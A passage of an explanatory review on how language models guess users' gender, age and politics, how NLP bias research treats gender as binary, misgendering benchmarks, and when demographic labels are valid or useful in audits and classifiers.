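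Steering worked much less well when the user had not stated an identity. The researchers steered the models toward the pattern for "no information", but this generally failed to remove the stereotype from their answers and sometimes strengthened it. When the conversation had covered topics associated with Hispanic people, steering raised the share of Llama's answers that mentioned only that group from 34% to 42%. The correction that worked therefore needs someone to supply the right label, and it holds that label fixed for the whole conversation. It suits a man who has stated his gender and asks for a story about himself, but it cannot help a user who prefers not to state an identity.

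### When answers depend on the guess

A wrong guess in author profiling lowers a score, but a chatbot's wrong guess can change the help someone receives. If it infers from a man's interest in clothing design that he is a woman, it may suggest a dress when he asks what to wear to a black-tie wedding. A 17-year-old who writes formally and asks about renting a flat may get advice that assumes he can sign the contract. The user may not notice the guess, especially if it only affects what the chatbot leaves out. ChatGPT's age prediction can also restrict what an adult sees.

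A guess can also last beyond one conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, stored opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, both of which carry over to new chats. The opinions covered guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes but never named a party. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions about other subjects. The answers for the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic user "democracy" and "global".

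Here the users had stated their opinions outright, so ChatGPT had good evidence of their politics. The study covers only three accounts and one older model, GPT-4o, so it cannot show how common such shifts are. But if ChatGPT had inferred someone's politics incorrectly, the mistake could have affected later chats on unrelated subjects in the same way. Users can ask ChatGPT what it has stored about them and have it delete items, but what it stores is hard to predict. It saved nothing after the researchers had repeated their statements ten times, and later saved one of them on the first try.

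Correct guesses can also do harm. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a study by Yida Chen and colleagues in which users whom a model assumed to be men received longer and more detailed answers than those it assumed to be women. A woman whose gender the model guessed correctly would lose out, so more accurate guesses would not solve the problem.

Where a tailored answer would really help, a chatbot should use its guess only if the guess is likely enough to be right. Let p be the probability that it is right, g the benefit of a correctly tailored answer over a general one, and l the loss from a wrongly tailored one. Tailoring is worthwhile on average when

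p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, p must be above 75%. Lee's results show that a program could make serious errors if it used a model's stated confidence for p. On the three exam answers, DeepSeek V4's average confidence was 88%, which is above the threshold, but it was right only 23% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average confidence of 67% was below the threshold.

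## Binary gender in language models and in research on bias

A chatbot that suggests a dress to a man has misidentified the user's gender. Research on gender bias in language models is more often about the people a text mentions, as when a program treats a nurse as a woman by default. Researchers use "gender" for the user, for the people mentioned, and for two properties of words, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

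### Four things called gender

Suppose a woman writes in German, "Die neue Lehrkraft ist Vater von zwei Kindern, und sie fängt morgen an" (the new teacher is a father of two and starts tomorrow). The sentence has gender in four senses:

- Grammatical gender is a system of noun classes that other words must agree with, as Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, explains. "Lehrkraft" (teacher) is feminine, so it takes the pronoun "sie" whether the teacher is a man or a woman.
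- Referent gender is the gender of the person mentioned, here a man.
- Author gender is the gender of the writer, here a woman.
- Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning. "Vater" (father) is masculine in this sense.

"Sie" also means "she" in German, so a translation program that wrongly treats the noun's grammatical gender as the teacher's own will write "she starts tomorrow".

English nouns have no grammatical gender, but programs still confuse the other senses of gender. In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite a text in which Eli Thompson cooks dinner "for the husband", and the model changed the phrase to "her husband". The word "husband" gives the gender of the man Eli cooks for, not Eli's. The model seems to have relied on the assumption that anyone with a husband is a woman.

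Bias researchers have made similar mistakes. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) criticise papers that called the sentence "he gave birth" meaningless or nonsensical. The sentence is unusual, but some trans men give birth, and the pronoun "he" does not describe a person's body. Several papers also used a list of words supposedly gendered by definition, including "uterus" and "testosterone".

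### How bias researchers define gender

Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in NLP to find out what the field means by gender. Of these, 159 (90%) treated gender as binary, considering only men and women. The share was 118 of 126 (94%) in the first round of papers and 41 of 50 (82%) in the second, which covered 2020 and 2021. Hafner and colleagues, who applied Butler's ideas to language models, report that over 93% of all the papers treated gender as binary, but that figure is true only of the first round.

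The decline may reflect a change in the field, but the researchers also took the first set of papers from the bibliographies of earlier surveys and the second from database searches. Other views of gender were even rarer in the first round than the figure suggests, because seven of the eight papers that Devinney and colleagues did not count as binary never made clear what they meant by gender.

About half the papers in each round never discussed what gender is. The share that acknowledged that gender is not binary but used only two categories rose from about a fifth in the first round to about a third in the second.

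Existing data help keep the practice going. One of the papers used two categories to stay compatible with earlier datasets. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses two categories because it compares a language model with official US employment figures, which count only women and men and so provide no figure for a third category.

For the years since, *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 papers that deal explicitly with LGBTQIA+ people. About 30% of them examined problems with gender-neutral or newly coined pronouns. Weber and colleagues conclude that many researchers still work with a binary view of gender. But they chose papers that engage with queer communities, so their survey cannot show whether the 90% figure has fallen across bias research as a whole. It does show that researchers can give up the binary and still keep fixed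 categories, because every paper that specifically studied queerness relied on a list of gender and sexual identities.

### Testosterone and "a man"

Hafner and colleagues examined whether language models tie gender to biological sex. They tested 16 models, ranging from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the researchers measured these probabilities instead of asking the models questions.

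One of their openings was "The person who has testosterone is". They recorded the probability that each model would continue with "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" or "two-spirit". If a model splits a word into pieces, the word's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities.

Suppose a model gives "a man" a probability of 2% and "a woman" 0.5%. It splits "nonbinary" into "non" (0.1%), "bi" (10% after "non") and "nary" (50% after "nonbi"). The probability of "nonbinary" is the product of these, 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 0.005%. "A man" is therefore four times as likely as "a woman" and 400 times as likely as "nonbinary". The researchers compared probabilities by taking the logarithm of such ratios, which is zero when two continuations are equally likely.

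The test used ten openings, five about male characteristics, such as a prostate, and five about female ones, such as a uterus. The largest Llama and Mistral models ranked "a man" first for all five male characteristics and "a woman" first for all five female ones. No model ranked any of the other five terms first.

These associations can be accurate. Most people with a prostate are men, and a program that predicts text well will learn that. The harm comes from treating the tendency as a rule, for instance if a medical program never considers prostate cancer in a trans woman.

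A term can be less likely than "a man" and still be a plausible description of a person, so the researchers compared the other five terms with 47 unrelated nouns, including "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, all five had a lower probability than the median unrelated noun. The same was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" in Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models.

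Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that some models have not learned what these words mean. But a model can learn a word's meaning and still give it a low probability because it is rare, and "genderqueer" is surely rarer than "courthouse" in most text. A better test would compare the probability of "genderqueer" after an opening about a person and after one about a building.

Larger models associated sex with gender more strongly. The researchers scored each model on how far it favoured the conventional pairings, such as testosterone with "a man", over all others. Scores ranged from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, and their rank correlation with model size was 0.89. The formula printed in the paper would give much larger numbers, so these scores are more useful for ranking the models than as exact ratios.

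The score also depends partly on how common the words are. Even if the word "testosterone" had no effect on a model's predictions, the model would still give "a man" a higher probability than "genderfluid", which would raise its score. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the probability of the same words after two different openings, for example "a man" after "testosterone" and after "estrogen". Larger models linked "a man" more consistently with male characteristics on this measure as well, so size probably strengthens the association, though how much is less clear.

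The researchers also tested openings such as "The person who is transgender has", followed by each of 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the terms for trans and gender-diverse people raised the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones. They did not compare these results with actual rates of illness, so they cannot say how much of the pattern is prejudice. Some of it clearly has no medical basis, such as GPT-2 linking coronavirus less with these terms than with "a man".

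### From probabilities to chatbots

None of these 16 models was a chatbot. Developers make a chatbot by training a model like these further, which changes how it answers. The probabilities show what associations a chatbot may start with, but not how often it will write something wrong about a user or a patient.

Even without further training, a model's probabilities can be a poor guide to what it writes. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared the two as measures of misgendering, or referring to someone with words that do not match their gender. They gave six models texts that made a person's pronouns clear. One test checked whether the next sentence was more probable with the correct pronoun than with the alternatives. The other checked the first pronoun the model wrote when it continued the text.

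The two tests disagreed in 20.2% of cases. They agreed in the rest, but two tests that both find few errors will often agree by chance. In one of the three datasets, the correlation between their results was close to zero for almost every model and pronoun, so a model's result on the probability test for a sentence barely predicted whether it would misgender the person when it wrote freely.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that language models were more likely to produce "they" and less likely to produce "he" when the prompt made it obvious that the test was about gender. Models may therefore seem more neutral in tests than they are in ordinary use.

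### Misgendering by language models

In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) asked 19 non-binary people how language technology could harm them. The respondents tried three kinds of program, and for each kind more than 84% could think of a harmful result.

One of the three tasks was coreference resolution, which means deciding whom or what a word refers to. In "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team. They scored the most goals", for example, "they" means Alice, but a program may link it to the team. Respondents worried that such a program could force someone to sign a lease that calls them "he" or "she". They thought machine translation could cause the most severe harm, for example if a wrongly gendered medical document led to the wrong care.

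Respondents described harms that could happen, so the survey does not show how often those harms occur. All 19 respondents were familiar with AI, and 17 were white. Their answers are more useful as a list of harms to test for.

Dev and colleagues also tested whether BERT, an early language model, would keep using the right pronoun for a person. After a sentence with "his", it predicted "he" 86% of the time. After "their", it predicted "they" 52% of the time. After "xir", it never predicted "xe", a neopronoun (a newer alternative to "he", "she" and "they").

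Some later models do far better. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the July 2025 versions of five such models. They gave each model a statement such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and a sentence about Aamari with the pronoun missing. The table shows how often the models filled the gap correctly without worked examples.

| Model | he | she | they | xe |
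|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 86% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 89% | 64% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 16% | 24% | 47% |

In the original 2023 version of this test, the average for neopronouns was 7.6%. DeepSeek-V3 did even worse with "he", so its low scores do not point to a problem with neopronouns. It probably misinterpreted the task, because its overall accuracy rose from 28% to 89% after the researchers showed it a few examples.

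This is an easy test, because the input states which pronouns to use. Kotek and colleagues set a more realistic one. They had 100 people write a total of 640 short texts, and in April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each as journalism and as comedy. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she", following stereotypes such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. The models also sometimes turned one person into several. For example, a text about meeting "Mr. Jackson next door" that referred to him as "they" became a joke about "the Jacksons".

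Some of these errors are debatable. One text referred to "Mrs. Thompson" as "they", and GPT-4o wrote "she", which fits the title but not the pronoun. The writers had been given such combinations to use, which are probably uncommon in ordinary text. Since errors were most frequent with titles and family words, the overall error rate may be higher than in everyday use.

Models also have trouble when a text mentions more than one person. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) tested seven models on short German texts. Each text introduced someone with a pronoun and later referred to that person again, in most cases after describing somebody else. Human readers chose the right pronoun every time. The models were right about 67% of the time for "er" (he), 63% for "sie" (she), 67% for the neopronoun "xier" and 23% for another neopronoun, "en". In most of their errors, they repeated the other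 person's pronoun.

The models could copy the neopronoun "xier" when the text had already used it, but they almost never chose a neopronoun if the text had not yet used a pronoun for the person, even when the noun was in a gender-neutral form. Mewes and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Gautam in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did barely better than chance on similar English texts about more than one person.

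The chatbots that Tang and Kotek tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may make fewer of these errors.

### More categories, or none

One response to binary labels is to add categories, for example a third class for non-binary people. The best argument for this is that it reveals problems two categories hide. Devinney and colleagues sorted news stories by whether they were about men, women or neither, and found that the "neither" stories were mostly about mixed groups of people. Their data contained almost no non-binary people, so they collected other texts. Hafner and colleagues found an association between gender-diverse people and mental illness, which they would have missed if they had tested only "a man" and "a woman".

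Dev and colleagues object that a single third category lumps together people who have little in common. An agender person has no gender, while a genderfluid person's gender changes. Dev and colleagues also doubt that language models should represent gender as discrete categories at all.

This second objection applies to a list of any length, because adding a third class still leaves the labels discrete and static. Some non-binary people accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere, and six of the 19 survey respondents used more than one set of pronouns. A dataset could allow several labels per person and let them be updated over time. But Dev and colleagues expect that a model designed to allow for change would still treat people as moving from one gender to another at a definite moment, and they consider this harmful too.

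Tang and colleagues' work shows how a third class can become as rigid as the first two. In another of their tests, a model reads "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and has to say whether Alex is male, female or non-binary. Only "non-binary" counts as correct. Many people who use "xe" would agree with that description, but Dev and colleagues point out that pronouns do not correspond one-to-one with genders. GPT-4o gave the expected answer for neopronouns 99.9% of the time, but this result doesn't show that everyone who uses these pronouns is non-binary.

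Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that the problem is binary thinking in general, which also leads researchers to treat bias as either present or absent and to assume that women and men are mirror images. Calado prefers methods that increase the variety of gender expression in language. Weber and colleagues describe people who refuse to let any system categorise them. They also report that some queer theorists consider data science incompatible with queerness, while others want to rebuild it with data that communities gather themselves.

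If researchers give up categories, they cannot show that a program works worse for some people than for others. Dev and colleagues found BERT's failure with "xe" only because they counted that pronoun separately from "he" and "she". Weber and colleagues acknowledge that refusal is hard to study in NLP, because by definition it resists annotation and evaluation.

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of gender categories. The case for more categories is strongest when a researcher compares results across many people, while objections to using any categories are strongest when a program assigns a gender to one person. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title, where "imputation" means filling in missing values in a dataset by statistical estimation.

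Some tasks do not require a program to know anyone's gender. To write about a person named Aamari, for example, it needs only the right pronouns, which Aamari can supply without choosing an identity from a list. Those pronouns can depend on the audience. If Aamari uses "she" at work and "xe" among friends, a program that permanently stores one set will use the wrong pronouns in one of those settings, and could reveal to an employer something Aamari had told only friends.

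## When group labels are justified, and what can replace them

A program that writes about one person needs only the right pronouns, but an employer that wants to know whether it pays women less than men has to sort its staff into groups. It could use payroll records, employees' own statements, or managers' perceptions. Each method would produce a column labelled "gender", and the three columns would match for most employees, but the choice of method matters because they would differ for a few.

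### What a column of labels measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what researchers intend it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish it from reliability, the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. They describe a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. Black patients with the same needs as white patients had very different past costs, because cost also reflects access to care. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. A program like this can predict costs accurately and still miss people who need care.

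*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that researchers with an unreliable measure may be able to keep their theory and improve how they apply it. Repeating an invalid measure more carefully will not help.

Perfect agreement between annotators does not establish what their labels measure. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of computer-generated faces for pain research, two people sorted the faces by gender and age and agreed every time. Their agreement is good evidence of how the faces look, at least to those two people, but it cannot be evidence of anyone's identity or date of birth because the faces do not belong to real people.

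A label recorded for a real person can refer to at least four things. Legal or administrative status is what an official record contains. Self-identification is how people describe themselves. Perception is what others take them to be. Linguistic practice is how they speak or write, which can change with the situation.

Evan Dong and Angelina Wang, in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of a woman named Alex. People might take her for a man from her name and for a woman from her appearance. Suppose she applies for a job, her passport lists her as female, and a dataset lists her as male, a label inferred from her first name.

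| Target | Evidence that would settle it | Is "male" correct for Alex? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Her passport | No |
| Self-identification | Her own answer | No |
| Perception by a recruiter who reads her CV | Recruiters' guesses from CVs | Yes |
| Perception by an interviewer | Interviewers' guesses after meeting her | No |
| Linguistic practice | Her writing in several situations | Her name cannot show this |

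High accuracy does not show what a program has measured. Suppose legal sex and stated gender differ for ten people in a group of 1,000. One program reproduces the legal record perfectly, so it agrees with stated gender for 990 people. Another predicts stated gender and makes ten random errors. Both score 99% as measures of stated gender, but the first is wrong about all ten people whose stated gender differs from their legal sex. A researcher can tell the programs apart only by checking their results for those ten people.

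The mismatch can be larger for perceived gender. For 16% of the Twitter users in the Dutch guessing game, most readers' guesses differed from the recorded gender. The recorded label would therefore be a poor substitute for readers' impressions, even if it matched how every user described their own gender.

### Do group labels help programs with other tasks?

If women and men write differently, a program that knows an author's gender might interpret the text better. Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, tested this on reviews from five countries on Trustpilot, a website where customers rate companies. Hovy trained one classifier on women's and men's reviews mixed together, one on women's reviews alone, and one on men's alone. Hovy then classified each test review with either the mixed classifier or the one for its author's gender, and did the same for reviewers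 under 35 and over 45.

The classifiers had three tasks: deciding whether a review was negative, neutral or positive, identifying the type of company, and predicting the author's age when given gender, or gender when given age. Using the author's age or gender group raised the average F1 score by 0.04 to 0.55 points out of 100, depending on the task and the trait. Scores rose in 23 of the 30 comparisons, and eight of the rises were statistically significant. One fall was also significant: in Germany, using the age group reduced the score for identifying the type of company from 56.9 to 55.4.

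In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) used the same website but started from a newer, stronger language model, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They trained it further on reviews to fill in missing words and predict the author's gender or age group. They trained a control model on the same reviews, but only to fill in missing words. The table gives average F1 scores for the five countries.

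| Task | No further training | Missing words only | Missing words and author's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, gender data | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Type of company, gender data | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Sentiment, age data | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Type of company, age data | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |

Most of the improvement came from training on more reviews. A second way of training the model to predict the author's group gave similar results. When Hung and colleagues started with single-language models, gender information added about half a point for sentiment, while age information left the score a point below the control. The models trained to predict age groups were slightly worse at it than the control. Gender information may have a small real benefit, but the models learned little from these methods about how groups write.

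### Group averages and individual members

Other researchers have tried to predict how individual readers will judge a text. People disagree about which comments are toxic, and average judgments differ between some groups. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, white annotators may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, but this does not mean that every white annotator is more likely to do so.

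Suppose women label 55% of a set of comments as toxic on average and men label 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each gender. In a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the five-point gap is more than seven times its standard error, so a researcher can be confident that it exists. But if the rates follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman will have a higher rate than a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time. Gender accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

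*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group labels improve models of real judgments, using 111,780 ratings of online comments by 5,002 Americans. The basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. The researchers then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random, keeping the groups about the same size.

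The real groups did not help. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 with the basic model, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was statistically significant for any trait. Some groups, such as the 23 non-binary annotators, were too small for a clear answer.

The basic model already knew how each person had rated other comments, which leaves little for a group label to add. In a simple statistical model, the best estimate of someone's rate is a weighted average of the person's own record and the group's average:

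weight on own record = n / (n + σ² / τ²)

Here n is the number of ratings the person has given, σ is the standard deviation of a single rating, and τ is the standard deviation of rates across members of the group. In the invented example, σ is about 50 points, because each rating is yes or no, and τ is 15, so σ²/τ² is about 11. Annotators in the study gave 22 ratings on average, of which about 17 were available for training. The weight on a person's own record would be 17/(17 + 11), or 61%. Replacing the average for everyone with the average for women would move the estimate by only 39% of 2.5 points, or about one point.

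Group labels should be more useful for people the model has never seen. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and the annotator's ID number.

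When the same annotators appeared in training and testing, demographic information helped a little, but annotators' identification numbers helped much more, and adding demographic information to the numbers made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, neither gave a meaningful improvement. The researchers then compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who shared a common one, and found that the gains from demographic information came mainly from the first group. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description works as an identification number, so the model can learn how she rates texts without learning anything about Hispanic women.

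Some studies do find that demographic information improves predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Eve Fleisig and colleagues got better predictions from it than from identification numbers. *Gen-Z* (2023) better predicted whether a comment was empowering or condescending by including facts such as the gender of the person addressed. That information concerns the situation as well as the person, since the same remark can be condescending to one listener and not to another.

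In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) offer a partial explanation for the mixed results. They split a collection of hate speech ratings into training and test data in 1,400 ways, always testing on new comments and annotators. Demographic information helped most when annotators largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. Agreement in the training data makes patterns easier to learn, and disagreement in the test data leaves more variation that annotators' backgrounds can explain.

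In one favourable case, demographic information raised a model's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0. AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful comment above a harmless one. Giving the model other annotators' demographic information lowered the score to 64.5, so the gain depended on having the right annotator's details. But a different model scored 78.0 on the same data from the text alone, and demographic information added only 0.2. Cai and Zafarani also tried describing the annotator to three language models without training them further. They used two datasets, and the score fell in five of the six tests.

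### The case for discrete labels

A label can be almost useless for predicting one person's behaviour and still be necessary for comparing groups. Dong and Wang cite the finding that women in the United States earned 85% of what men earned in 2024. Calculating that figure requires data on workers' genders.

Sometimes the organisation that needs checking has no demographic data. US law originally limited how much of it lenders could collect, to prevent deliberate discrimination. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, therefore estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and locations, and found racial disparities in car loans. Companies and politicians who wanted to limit the regulator's powers attacked its estimates as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang warn that treating all estimated labels as invalid would make such discrimination harder to challenge.

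This argument succeeds. A continuous score could reveal some disparities, for instance if pay fell as people appeared more feminine, but most anti-discrimination law protects listed categories. The labels do not have to be perfect either. Suppose that two groups are the same size and that the labels are wrong at random for a share e of each. Then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Random labeling errors make disparities look smaller. With 2% of labels wrong, a 15-point gap would appear as 14.4 points. Errors related to pay could make the gap look larger or smaller.

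But an audit does not justify every use of the labels it needs. Dong and Wang separate the validity of an estimate from its legitimacy. They consider gender prediction illegitimate, even when accurate, because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They would allow it only when an audit brings a benefit that researchers cannot reasonably achieve another way. They also follow the writer Julia Serano in distinguishing discrimination against women and femininity from discrimination against people who depart from gender norms. Labels inferred from names can help measure discrimination against women but are unsuited to measuring discrimination against trans and non-binary people.

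Another defence of discrete labels is that people treat each other according to perceived categories. A man who harasses women in the street chooses his targets by the gender he perceives. Perceived gender is the right label for studying his behaviour, because self-identification would misclassify a non-binary person whom he took for a woman.

The choice between perceived and stated gender can also change the size of a measured gap. Suppose recruiters read all men's names and one in ten women's names as male, and reply to 30% of applicants with names they read as male and 20% of the rest. An audit by perceived gender finds a gap of 10 points. An audit by stated gender finds a gap of 9 points, because women receive replies 21% of the time. The first audit measures how recruiters respond to names, while the second measures the difference in reply rates between men and women.

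Observers also tend to use only two categories. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that annotators of another photograph collection labelled fewer than 1% of perceived genders "nonbinary". Two categories may therefore describe first impressions well, but they would be useless for finding non-binary people. Perceived gender suits discrete labels better than fixed ones, because recruiters and interviewers can perceive the same person differently. Dong and Wang recommend asking recruiters what gender they perceive from a CV and using the label only in that setting.

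Legal age thresholds, such as 18, also require discrete labels. But a service can work these out from a date of birth when it needs them, so the law does not require a static label.

Coarse labels can work well in aggregate. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) estimated the gender and race of 5,670 computer science academics from their names and from how others perceived them. The estimates matched survey answers on gender for 98% of respondents and on race for 92%. The researchers also used the survey to choose their method's settings, so these figures may be slightly too high. They say the labels reflect the population as a whole, not how individual academics identify.

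Using gender labels to estimate the share of women in a population is reasonable. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 250 women, and a method mislabels 2% of women and 2% of men. It records 5 women as men and 15 men as women, so it estimates that there are 260 women, an error of one percentage point. If a program used the same labels to address everyone by title, it would misgender 20 people.

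### What each replacement repairs and costs

Replacing a fixed label with something more detailed repairs some problems and leaves others.

| Replacement | What it repairs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Other people's guesses and lists that omit some identities | Missing or false answers, and many answers to group |
| Several labels | Categories that overlap | More annotation, and small groups for each combination |
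| Continuous score | Sharp borders between differences of degree | A score depends on the features chosen and their weights |
| Distribution of perceptions | A single guess that hides disagreement | Many observers, who may share a stereotype |
| Separate terms for person and situation | Differences in audience or topic that look like identity | Several texts by each person in different situations |
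| No inference of the trait | Wrong or unwanted guesses about individuals | No way to compare groups without other data |

Self-description gives people the most control, but it does not always produce more categories. Brian Larson, who studies legal writing, let participants in one study type their gender into an empty box. They gave eight different answers, including "Fem", "female", "M" and "Cis Male". Larson sorted these into two groups, which he named Gender F and Gender M to show that the categories were his own. Users can also lie, or use the same word to mean different things. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) used labels that Reddit users had attached to their accounts, and points out that some people describe their sex with the words that others use for their gender.

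Assigning more than one label suits texts that fit several dialects and people in two stages of life at once. Each label can still go out of date unless the dataset records when it applied.

A continuous score can also go out of date. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974, scores people on traits that its designer associated with masculinity, such as independence, and femininity, such as sympathy. Jean Twenge later found that women's masculinity scores had risen steadily over 15 years. The scale measured differences of degree, but it still relied on the stereotypes of the early 1970s. Dialect density has a different weakness because it gives every feature equal weight.

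A dataset could record the distribution of readers' perceptions by storing the share who took an author for a woman. If readers are evenly divided, the standard error of that share is about 3.5 percentage points with the 210 guesses per user in the Dutch game, but 17 points with nine readers. Adding readers reduces this error but would not remove the effect of a stereotype they share.

Separate terms for person and situation deal with the problem that no label for a person can solve. A simple model is

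measured value = overall average + person + situation + remainder

Suppose a woman's speech has a dialect density of 0.30 with her sister and 0.10 with her boss, while speakers like her average 0.20 with family and 0.08 at work. The overall average for these speakers is 0.14, so talking to family adds 0.06 and talking at work subtracts 0.06. Her own average is 0.20, which is 0.06 above theirs, so the model predicts 0.26 with her sister and 0.14 with her boss. Her actual density is 0.04 higher than predicted with her sister and 0.04 lower with her boss, which means that she changes her speech more than speakers like her do on average. With only one recording per person, the model could not separate the effects of person and situation, because each person would appear in only one situation.

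When a program can do its job without knowing a trait, the best default is not to infer it. A speech recogniser, for example, does not need to know a speaker's race. The people who audit the program may still need labels that the program should not have. Koenecke and colleagues had to know which speakers were Black to compare error rates by race.

### From a question to an error report

Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, proposes four guidelines for deciding when and how to use gender labels:

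- Explain what "gender" means in the study.
- Avoid the variable unless the research question requires it.
- Report how each person or text received its label.
- Respect the difficulties people may have in stating their gender.

Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard" but accepts perceived gender when the question is how people treat one another, such as whether a teacher favours boys. One reviewer worried that the second guideline, to use gender only when necessary, would discourage checks for bias, but Larson replied that gender is a necessary variable in such checks. The third guideline, to explain how gender was assigned, would have made older studies easier to judge. Herring and Paolillo, for example, assigned genders to bloggers partly from "gender-indexical language" but gave no examples of how they did it. They were studying whether women and men use language differently,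 so readers need to know how much the labels depended on language.

The Trustpilot reviews show how the guidelines work in practice. Suppose a company uses a program to sort reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and wants to know whether the program misclassifies men's reviews more often than women's. The company needs gender labels to answer this, and because the question is which customers the program serves badly, the labels should record self-identified gender. The best evidence is the gender reviewers entered in their profiles.

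Hovy also inferred missing genders from first names when at least 95% of the people with that name who stated a gender gave the same one. Even then, the data included a gender for only 62% of British users and 47% of German ones. For the audit, the company should store stated and inferred genders in separate columns and report errors separately for users with stated, inferred and unknown genders. If the error gap between women and men were much larger for inferred genders, the names might be part of the cause.

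The existing age groups leave out everyone between 35 and 45, and a reviewer's group can change as they get older. The company should instead store the year of birth and the date of each review, then choose age groups to suit its question. Only 7% of British users and 3% of French users had given their age, so the results would apply to a minority unusually willing to disclose it.

The table shows F1 scores for sentiment from Hung and colleagues' model before any further training on reviews. A higher score means fewer errors.

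| Country | Women | Men | Under 35 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 69.2 | 64.8 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Germany | 66.1 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 55.0 |
| United States | 66.3 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| United Kingdom | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| France | 69.3 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| Average | 68.4 | 65.7 | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The score is lower for men in every country, by 2.7 points on average. The averages for the two age groups are almost identical, but the score is higher for older reviewers in Germany and for younger ones in France. There are only about 1,200 test reviews per age group in Germany and 1,300 in France, so each of those gaps is little more than one standard error and could easily be chance. The gender gaps come from much larger samples.

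These scores do not yet show how the company's own program treats customers, because Hung and colleagues tuned the model for sentiment separately on each group's reviews and then tested it on that group. To find out, the company would have to run its one program on both groups' reviews. The results do suggest that men's reviews are harder to classify even for a program tuned on them, so a shortage of men's reviews during tuning cannot explain the gap.

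A comparison between groups should also report which errors each group suffers. If a system classifies a complaint as praise, a dissatisfied customer may get no reply, while classifying a neutral review as positive does less harm. Evaluators should then repeat the comparison within each type of company. On Trustpilot, men most often review sellers of computers and accessories and women most often review pet suppliers, so the gap in sentiment scores could come from what people buy.

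Further training on reviews narrowed the average gap from 2.7 points to 2.3 without gender information, and to 2.4 with it. Researchers needed gender labels to find the gap, but giving those labels to the model did not reduce it further.
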